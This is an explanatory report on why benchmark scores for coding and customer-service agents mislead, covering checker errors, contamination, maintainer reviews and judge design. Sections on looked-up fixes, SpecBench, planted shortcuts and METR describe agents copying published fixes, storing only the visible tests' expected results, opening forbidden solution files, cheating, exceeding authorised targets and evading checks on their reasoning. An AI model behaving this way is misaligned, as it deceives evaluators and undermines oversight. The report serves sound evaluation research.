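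Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4% of correct ones. The models did best when the checker only had to examine which tools an agent had called. When it had to examine the state of an environment, the models accepted an average of 27.7% of correct solutions.

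In the detailed records for nine models, checkers that rejected everything accounted for at least 87.9% of each model's false rejects.

In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra listed the tools that an agent could use and rejected any solution that used another. The list left out a harmless lookup of a customer's past disputes, which the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions without running them. In a shopping task, a checker identified office items with a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected every correct solution.

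The models had tested their own checkers, but these tests missed the errors for two reasons. Sometimes the test solutions shared the checker's mistaken assumption. For example, a checker that allowed repairs only in certain files passed a test with a repair in one of those files. In other cases, including the banking task, no correct solution passed during testing, and the model submitted the checker anyway. A developer can catch the second problem by running one known correct solution. Catching the first requires a correct solution that differs from the expected one in a way the task permits.

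Models that write unit tests make a different mistake: they try mostly ordinary inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Of these, 19.7% didn't run successfully, sometimes because the expected result was wrong. Among the tests that did run, the models tried empty inputs in only 38.8% of the cases where they were relevant. They tried negative inputs, which are needed to expose the bug in `largest`, in only 23.8% of relevant cases.

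### Why more samples don't fix a false accept

A developer with a checker can ask a model for many solutions and keep one that passes. This works well if the checker is perfect. If it sometimes accepts wrong solutions, selection can only help up to a limit, no matter how many solutions the model generates.

Suppose that 10% of a model's samples are correct and always pass, and that 5% of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 correct and 45 wrong ones pass. The share of passing samples that are correct is

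100 / (100 + 45) = 0.69

The developer keeps the first sample that passes. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will pass, but the one that does still has a 69% chance of being correct, whether it was the second sample or the two-hundredth.

| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one passes | Chance of ending with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 54% | 37% |
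| 10 | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | 96% | 66% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 69% |

The middle column shows the pass@k a benchmark would report. At 50 samples, the model appears to solve the task almost every time, but the developer would still end up with a wrong solution three times in ten.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* uses Stroebl and colleagues' (2024) analysis of this limit to explain why the two kinds of error have different effects. The paper reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work, so agents lost credit, and only two accepted incorrect work, but those two could limit what resampling achieves. False rejects can also lower the limit. If the checker in the example also rejected half of the correct samples, only 50 correct ones would pass alongside the 45 wrong ones, and the limit would fall to 53%. Accepting every correct sample and cutting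 the false-accept rate from 5% to 1% would raise the limit to 92%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the problem worse. If a model gets one task right 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, with the same 5% false-accept rate, about 90% of passing samples are correct on the first task and 17% on the second. With a single attempt at each, most passes come from the easier task, and 79% of all passes are correct. With 50 attempts at each, the model almost always gets a pass on both, and only 54% of the selected solutions are correct. Extra attempts mostly add passes on harder tasks, where a pass is the weakest evidence of a correct solution.

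Training on passing samples selects in the same way. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found that a plausible wrong patch could earn full reward on nearly a third of its executable training tasks.

### Stricter tests and fairer tests

Adding tests can reduce false accepts, but the new tests can also reject good solutions. For example, the description of `largest` doesn't mention empty lists. If the reference solution stops with an error on an empty list, a test generator may record that as the correct behaviour. The new test would then reject a function that returns "none", even though that is just as reasonable.

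Some of the new tests in *SWE-ABS* depended on details of the reference patch, even though its first stage includes a step to remove such tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found these tests in 53 of them, and corrected or removed the tests before calculating their results. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests would reject.

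When Yu, Cao and colleagues left out the 53 tasks where the first version of the tests had been unfair, the number of rejected patches fell from 2,184 to 1,683. Those tasks, a tenth of the total, therefore accounted for nearly a quarter of the rejections. The corrections to the tests may well have worked, but these are the rejections that most need an independent check.

A patch that fails an added test may still be correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 records of programs that passed a weaker set of tests but failed a larger one. Besides wrong programs, it had to allow for four other causes of failure: added tests that reject correct code, inputs that the task doesn't allow, differences in convention, and limits on time or memory.

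Repairing tests can change many verdicts while barely moving the average score. For *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code-writing tasks, auditors looked for errors in the descriptions, reference solutions and tests. The repairs changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points, so the average alone would not have revealed the problems with the old tests.

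Some improvements make a test stricter without rejecting correct solutions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* added a count of new records to the affected tests. This caught the duplicates and didn't reject any correct run, because a user who asks for one record doesn't want two. Making a test stricter in this way is much harder when the task description leaves several behaviours open.

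The benchmark's developer can then keep the test and add the missing requirement to the description. For `largest`, one sentence about empty lists would be enough. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tried this in an audit that began with 2,265 training tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. Two models compared every test condition with the task's description, and an agent then wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. According to the audit, the tests for 1,091 tasks rejected a valid fix.

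To repair a task, the researchers added a list of requirements to its description and, with one exception, left the tests unchanged. Two models then had to agree that the new text didn't reveal the solution, and the task had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded, which shows how hard it is to tell a model everything a test requires without revealing the fix.

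## Passing without solving: leaked answers and gamed tests

Better tests can keep a wrong patch from passing, but even a correct patch can give a false impression of the model's ability. In the SymPy task described earlier, a model might find the fault in `kernS` and repair it, or it might reproduce the developer's fix from its training data or from a copy it finds online while working. The patch is correct in each case, so testing it cannot show how the model produced it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model on private code, where there is no published fix to copy.

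An agent can also raise its score without doing what the evaluator wanted to measure, for example by writing a program that does little more than pass the tests it can see. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many also use the term for looking up answers. A program written just to pass the visible tests usually fails outside them, so extra tests can expose it, just as they can expose honest mistakes that weak tests missed.

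### Fixes the model had already seen

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its fixes come from popular public projects that many companies train on. OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which found many faulty tests, also checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the reference patch and the tests, then had 15 turns to get the model under study to reveal any information it already had about the task. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response added, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

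All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of both the fix and the description, including the line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and function that one fix changed and quoted the developer's comment word for word. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recall a fix when questioned might still have solved the task without it.

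Tasks that are nearly impossible to pass honestly give better evidence that memory raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good fix and fail. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had gained in the previous six months. That gain needn't have come from leakage, but leakage on this scale could be mistaken for similar progress.

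Some of this is ordinary expertise. A programmer who works with Django might also know about `edit_only`, and that knowledge helps on Django projects, but it doesn't carry over to unpublished code.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. The benchmark's builders chose public projects with licences that discourage companies from training on them. That gives some protection against memorised fixes, but an agent with web access could still look them up.

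### Looking the answer up

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how often agents retrieve a known fix instead of working one out. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how a model read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro and classified each one without seeing whether it had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's later history, which came with the task.

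Agents sometimes inferred that a fix must exist. One tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a data-processing program, but couldn't because the copy on its computer already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the later history removed and almost all internet access blocked. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

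At a score of 87.1%, 63% of the successes is about 55 tasks in every 100, but the score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the auditor was right, and the restrictions removed nothing else that the agent needed, Opus could solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. Counting every copied fix as a failure would therefore underrate the model.

Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, at its highest effort setting if it has one.

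| Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, erasing more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions. Opus 4.6 had hardly benefited from open access.

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, competes with the others in the table. Cursor also has a private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public ones. But Composer had the largest drop in the study on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and a company is very unlikely to invent a result that makes its own model look bad. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, another model developer, describes agents searching the same repository histories.

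The size of the drop depends on the setup. Jain notes that agents tried to find the fix more often when they were instructed to work without stopping. After Cursor copied SWE-bench's container images, SWE-bench removed the later history from its own, which eliminates one of the two main ways to find the fix.

Looking up fixes can also distort cost estimates. Vaughan (2026) points out in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that copying a patch takes far fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, than exploring the code and testing a repair. A customer with private code would then pay more per task and get fewer tasks solved than the benchmark suggested.

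### When the visible tests are all that works

A copied fix at least works, but an agent that aims only at the visible tests may produce a program that doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the gap between passing those tests and working correctly can get. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

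The agent can run a set of visible tests as it works, each of which checks one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires, such as a query that joins two tables and then groups the result. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining and grouping, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

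Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their gaps differed widely. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

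Weaker models had larger gaps, mainly because they did worse on the hidden tests, but even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged between 43 and 48 points with Claude Opus 4.6, depending on how the software around it selected which version of the program to improve next.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this measure the "reward hacking gap", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A program can have a gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others. A test that needs one feature passes 90% of the time, while a test that needs three passes 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, which is a gap of 17 points. A program that does nothing fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero.

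One example is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers did not build it for SpecBench, and it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. This gap reflects an omission in the large test suite used during its development, which contained only valid programs.

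The clearest case of gaming came from an agent working on the same compiler task. Its program only stored the expected results of the visible tests, and it passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software around the agent chose between versions by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler.

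Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably help. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Giving the agent more time can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment, agents tried to speed up short programs for graphics chips. After 10 rounds, 26.4% of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but none in realistic use. After 100 rounds, that share was 57.8%.

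Stronger models do better on SpecBench, whereas Cursor found that newer models gained more from open access. These results are compatible because building a large, coherent system and finding a published fix both take skill.

### Planting a shortcut and recording its use

An evaluator can measure how readily an agent takes shortcuts by planting one and recording whether the agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in 21 text games. In a word-guessing game, for example, they put the answer in a file that the agent could find. The software flags when an agent opens the file, so no judge has to interpret a transcript. Each run consisted of three games, and the 12 models tested used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, at 28.5%.

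Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder to the agent's computer that contained the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened or changed the planted files, under four sets of instructions.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
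|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but that could be chance, since there were fewer than 90 runs in each condition. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, but evaluators can do that only for leaks they already know about.

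The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because an agent that opened the files may have seen nothing wrong with doing so. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni say that a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note's text, as printed in their paper, only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them. Opening the files after a warning is much stronger evidence of a willingness to cheat.

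These rates also exclude any shortcut that the researchers didn't plant, and they don't predict behaviour on other kinds of shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran the four models other than Gemini on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring its instructions. Each model did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often of the four but gamed ImpossibleBench least often.

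In both the games and the command-line tasks, agents generally took the planted shortcuts more often when the task was harder. This is awkward for evaluators, who learn the most about a strong model's limits from the hardest tasks.

### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures task length by how long skilled people need.

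METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
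|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

The same runs can lead to very different estimates, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so only that method would put the time horizon above 20 hours.

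METR's estimates are even further apart because it has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

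Counting cheating as failure can underrate the model if, as in Cursor's study, the agent could have solved many of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with tasks it may be unable to do. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The 11.3-hour estimate would place it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

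OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but adds that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the remedies cost

New or private tasks are the best protection against memorised answers, but they are expensive. Having two people time themselves on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for faulty tests. OpenAI suggests GDPval, whose tasks professionals wrote privately, as one way forward. This avoids leaks, but trained reviewers grade the answers, so the results depend on opinion again. For tasks that do become public, OpenAI recommends password protection and marker text that helps developers keep the files out of training data.

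Restricting access during the task takes fewer resources. Epoch AI allows no network access in its runs of SWE-bench Verified and removes later commits from the repository. CAIS also hides later commits but blocks only GitHub's addresses, and it warns that stronger models may find ways around its restrictions. Superconductor, a company that publishes its own ranking of coding agents, closed the same two routes and then found no trace of the original fixes in the agents' logs.

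These restrictions don't remove what the model memorised in training. They also make the work less realistic, since programmers normally read documentation and search for known bugs. An evaluator can allow web access to measure how well an agent uses everything available, but then the score no longer shows whether the agent could have found the fix alone.

Hidden tests catch programs that satisfy only the visible ones. They take a lot of work to write, and SpecBench has 2,783 of them for its 30 tasks. They don't catch answers that were looked up, because a copied fix that works will pass them too.

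Transcript review can catch agents looking up answers, but it reintroduces a judge, often a language model. The judge decides whether the agent retrieved or exploited something, which is a narrower question than whether its solution is correct. A person can often check a finding of cheating by reading one line of the log. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

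Reviewers still miss some reward hacking. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a finding from EvilGenie that model judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did, but they also cite TRACE, a collection of transcripts in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacking. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 40 by solving them and 20 by cheating. A reviewer that catches 63% of the cheating and flags no legitimate passes removes about 13 passes, so the reported score is 47% instead of 40%.

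A low rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and its successor never did. That may be a real improvement, but METR had already warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to evade detection. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since reported that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades checks on its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

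## What a passing result leaves unmeasured

Even if the tests are sound and the agent did its own work, a project's maintainers may not want the patch that passed. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to send them all through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which writes to the standard error stream. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the stream.

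The output is the same as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`, so a test of the output gives the same result for both versions. But if a developer later changes that function to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. Under the grading criteria, this is therefore a reason to refuse the patch.

A test checks only what code does when it runs, so persuasive comments don't affect the result, and neither does how easy the code is to read or how safe it is to change.

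### What maintainers would merge

In a study published in March, METR (2026) examined how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would get through a maintainer's review. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had attempted the same 95 tasks.

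The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches were human. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, and METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

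The average merge rate was 24.2 points below the automated score after this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, which is roughly consistent with the counts. The average automated score is about 56% (265 passes in 475 attempts), so the adjusted gap represents about 43% of the passing patches and the raw gap about 63%.

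Dividing by 0.68 applies the correction for checker errors from the start of this report, with a false-reject rate of 0.32 and a false-accept rate of zero. It assumes that the maintainers never accept a patch they should refuse, and that they wrongly refuse good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the lower end.

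Maintainers refused some patches mainly for poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's conventions. They refused others mainly because the patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, failures that better tests might have caught. The gap therefore includes both correct patches that maintainers didn't want and wrong patches that passed weak tests.

The balance between these problems varied by model. Claude 4 Opus produced hardly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and fell short only on quality. Merge rates alone don't show this progress. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

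Reviewers' strictness doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also asked what percentage of the way each patch was to something the maintainer would merge, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard, but the agents' scores on it were still only about half their automated scores.

METR gave the agents some advantages by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after reading the reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Newer models may also do better.

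METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) suggests that the problem isn't limited to small fixes. The human patches for its 18 tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. On these larger tasks, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use because of problems with its tests, formatting or general quality.

The choice of standard can greatly affect forecasts. The Decoder reports that METR used these results to estimate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon, and got about 50 minutes using the tests but only about 8 using the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are less stable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The study also doesn't establish that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with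 a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### The right result without the required check

An agent can also leave a database in the correct state without following the rules. Suppose an airline gives refunds only for reservations cancelled within 24 hours of booking. A customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels her reservation and refunds her without checking the booking date. If she told the truth, the final state is correct and the agent passes, but the same behaviour would give a forbidden refund to a customer who booked last month.

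Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call the first case a near miss, or latent failure. The agent didn't break the policy's limit on cancellations, but only because the customer happened to qualify. To find such cases on tau2-bench's airline tasks, they used software that turns the written policy into short programs, one for each kind of change an agent can make. Their method then takes four steps:

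1. Find each command in the agent's log that changes the database.
2. Run the matching policy program and note which information it has to look up.
3. Search the earlier part of the log for that look-up, or for another that returns the same information.
4. Record a near miss if the agent never obtained the information but the final state is still correct.

A checker should accept equivalent look-ups because agents can often find the same fact in several ways. If it required one particular command, it would reject careful agents that used another.

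Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. The table gives near misses as a percentage of the runs that included at least one state-changing command.

| Model | Runs with a state-changing command (of 200) | Near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 144 | 8.4 |

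Qwen's low near-miss rate is misleading because it failed 61% of its runs, and failed runs can count in the denominator but can't be near misses. About 78 of its runs passed, and about 12 of those, or at least 15%, were near misses. Users need this percentage of passing runs to judge how far to trust a passing result.

The most common omission was not checking that a new flight was available before switching a customer to it. Agents also relied on the original reservation's payment method, which might no longer have been valid.

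These figures depend on the program that searches the logs. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of all runs for each of two agents. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly, so Rabinovich and colleagues used it for the main results. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for the other, because it often failed to find look-ups that were in the log.

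Counting individual commands gives higher rates. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in passing runs that should change the database, a plain agent skipped a required look-up before 25.4% of its changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. The paper also compared two policy-checking systems on a smaller set of retail tasks. They had nearly the same number of passing runs, 120 and 117, but one skipped a look-up before 34.7% of its changes and the other before 47.3%.

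Some broken rules matter less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect tau2-bench score and found agents doing sums in their messages when the rules required a calculator tool. A much more common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A company might care about the sums, because an agent will eventually get one wrong, but not mind the combined messages.

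Skipped checks are most dangerous when real customers behave differently from those in the benchmark. An agent that never looks up booking dates can get a perfect score on cancellations if the benchmark's customers always give the right date. If it then handles 1,000 real requests and 5% of the customers give a false date to get a refund, it will wrongly refund 50 of them.

An evaluator can expose this with an ordinary final-state check by adding tasks in which the customer lies, but covering every rule would take many such tasks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 43 requirements in the tau2-bench airline policy. For 29 of them, a checker can't tell whether the agent complied from the details of its command alone, and also needs the conversation or the earlier look-ups. Searching the log for required steps is therefore also useful, and a program can do it without a subjective judgment.

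### Which tasks have a reference result

Many tasks have no test suite or prepared database. The source of the reference result determines how much of the work a program can check.

| Reference result | Example | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | Fixing a bug that has tests | Whether the fix works |
| Code can compute it when needed | Reporting last week's audience sizes from a live database | Whether the figures are right |
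| People have to decide what is good | Advising a company on whether to close a division | Only parts, such as the figures in the advice |

The middle row also includes questions whose answers change over time. In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (2026), Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues at Adobe evaluate agents that answer questions about customer data. A written reference answer to "what were last week's audience sizes" is out of date a week later, so they write a small program for each question that calculates the answer from the same data while the agent is working.

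The agent may present its answer as a paragraph or a table, so a language model breaks both the response and the calculated result into single facts and matches them. Suppose the calculation gives four relevant facts, and the agent states five, of which three match. Precision, the share of the agent's facts that are correct, is 3/5. Recall, the share of the expected facts that it reported, is 3/4. The results list the missing fact and the two unsupported ones for a person to inspect. The model scores tone, conciseness and coverage of the question separately, so good scores on those don't offset factual errors.

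Tamhane and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three experts on 53 cases. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. The coefficient was 0.427 with a calculated reference, 0.331 with a written one and −0.379 with none. With so few cases, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but the judge clearly needed some kind of reference. Even with the calculated reference, agreement was far from perfect, so the judge still needed checking.

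Real tasks often combine all three kinds. A report on a struggling division might take past revenue from audited accounts, calculate this month's costs from a ledger and recommend closing the division. Accountants can agree on every figure and still disagree about the recommendation, because they give different weight to the jobs that would be lost. Confirming the figures is useful, but it doesn't evaluate the recommendation.

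### Why easily checked abilities get the most attention

A model developer can run a coding benchmark on every new version overnight and publish the result. It can also use the same kind of checker to reward the model during training. Doing either for business advice costs far more because someone has to read the answers. Abilities that a program can check are therefore likely to be measured, reported and trained more than equally valuable ones that it can't.

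The selection of benchmarks is consistent with this. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to American occupations. It found that agent development centres on programming and doesn't match the kinds of work where most labour and economic value are concentrated. Ease of checking probably isn't the only cause, since the people who build agents are mostly programmers and know which coding tasks are worth testing.

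Published scores can mislead anyone who treats them as a summary of a model's abilities. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that increase may reflect leaked fixes, but even if all of it were real, we could infer little from it about whether the models had become better at advising a client or explaining a diagnosis.

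Companies that use agents notice that these measurements are missing. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, Lu, Xu and colleagues found that 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update had improved their product. A quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

One benchmark contains 94 tasks from seven companies, including loosely worded requests and documents in mixed formats. Average scores ranged from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Grading methods differed by field, so the gap doesn't show how much harder one kind of work is than another. Still, it makes me doubt that a company could predict an agent's usefulness in human resources from its coding score.

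### What experts and judges add

The argument against model judges in this report mostly concerns questions that a test can answer better. No test can replace a reader in judging whether an explanation is clear or a plan is sensible. An evaluator who refuses to use any opinion effectively gives these qualities a weight of zero in the score.

OpenAI accepted this in February 2026, when it pointed to GDPval's expert-graded tasks alongside another coding benchmark. It said expert grading takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

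Expert opinion is also noisy. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Using more reviewers per item would reduce the random noise but cost more. Reviewers can also share a preference that a customer doesn't have, and averaging their grades won't remove it.

Expert work is easier to justify when evaluators can reuse it. Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total. Most of that effort went into tasks and grading criteria that evaluators can apply to any number of models, whereas METR's maintainers would have to start again with every new patch.

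### Letting tests and judges do different jobs

The safest way to combine tests with a judge is to let the tests decide whether an answer is correct and the judge score only what remains. In its simplest form,

score = correct × quality

where "correct" is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and the judge gives a quality between 0 and 1. Adding the two can reward the wrong answer. Suppose correctness counts for 40% of the score and quality for 60%. A polished wrong answer with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.54, while a correct but clumsy one with a quality of 0.2 gets only 0.52. Multiplying gives them 0 and 0.2.

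Multiplication also limits the effect of the judge biases found in earlier experiments. Flattery or a confident comment can still raise an answer's quality score, but it can't make up for failing the tests. The evaluator should publish the pass rate separately, so that readers can see a result the judge didn't influence.

FrontierCode follows this design with some changes. Each task has criteria called blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a patch that fails any of them gets zero. Blockers include correctness tests and can also cover requirements such as consistent use of `LOG_WARNING()`. If a patch passes all the blockers, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

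Programs can check some qualities that might seem to need the judge. FrontierCode tests whether an agent's own tests are meaningful by running them on the original broken code, where they should fail. It can also limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds.

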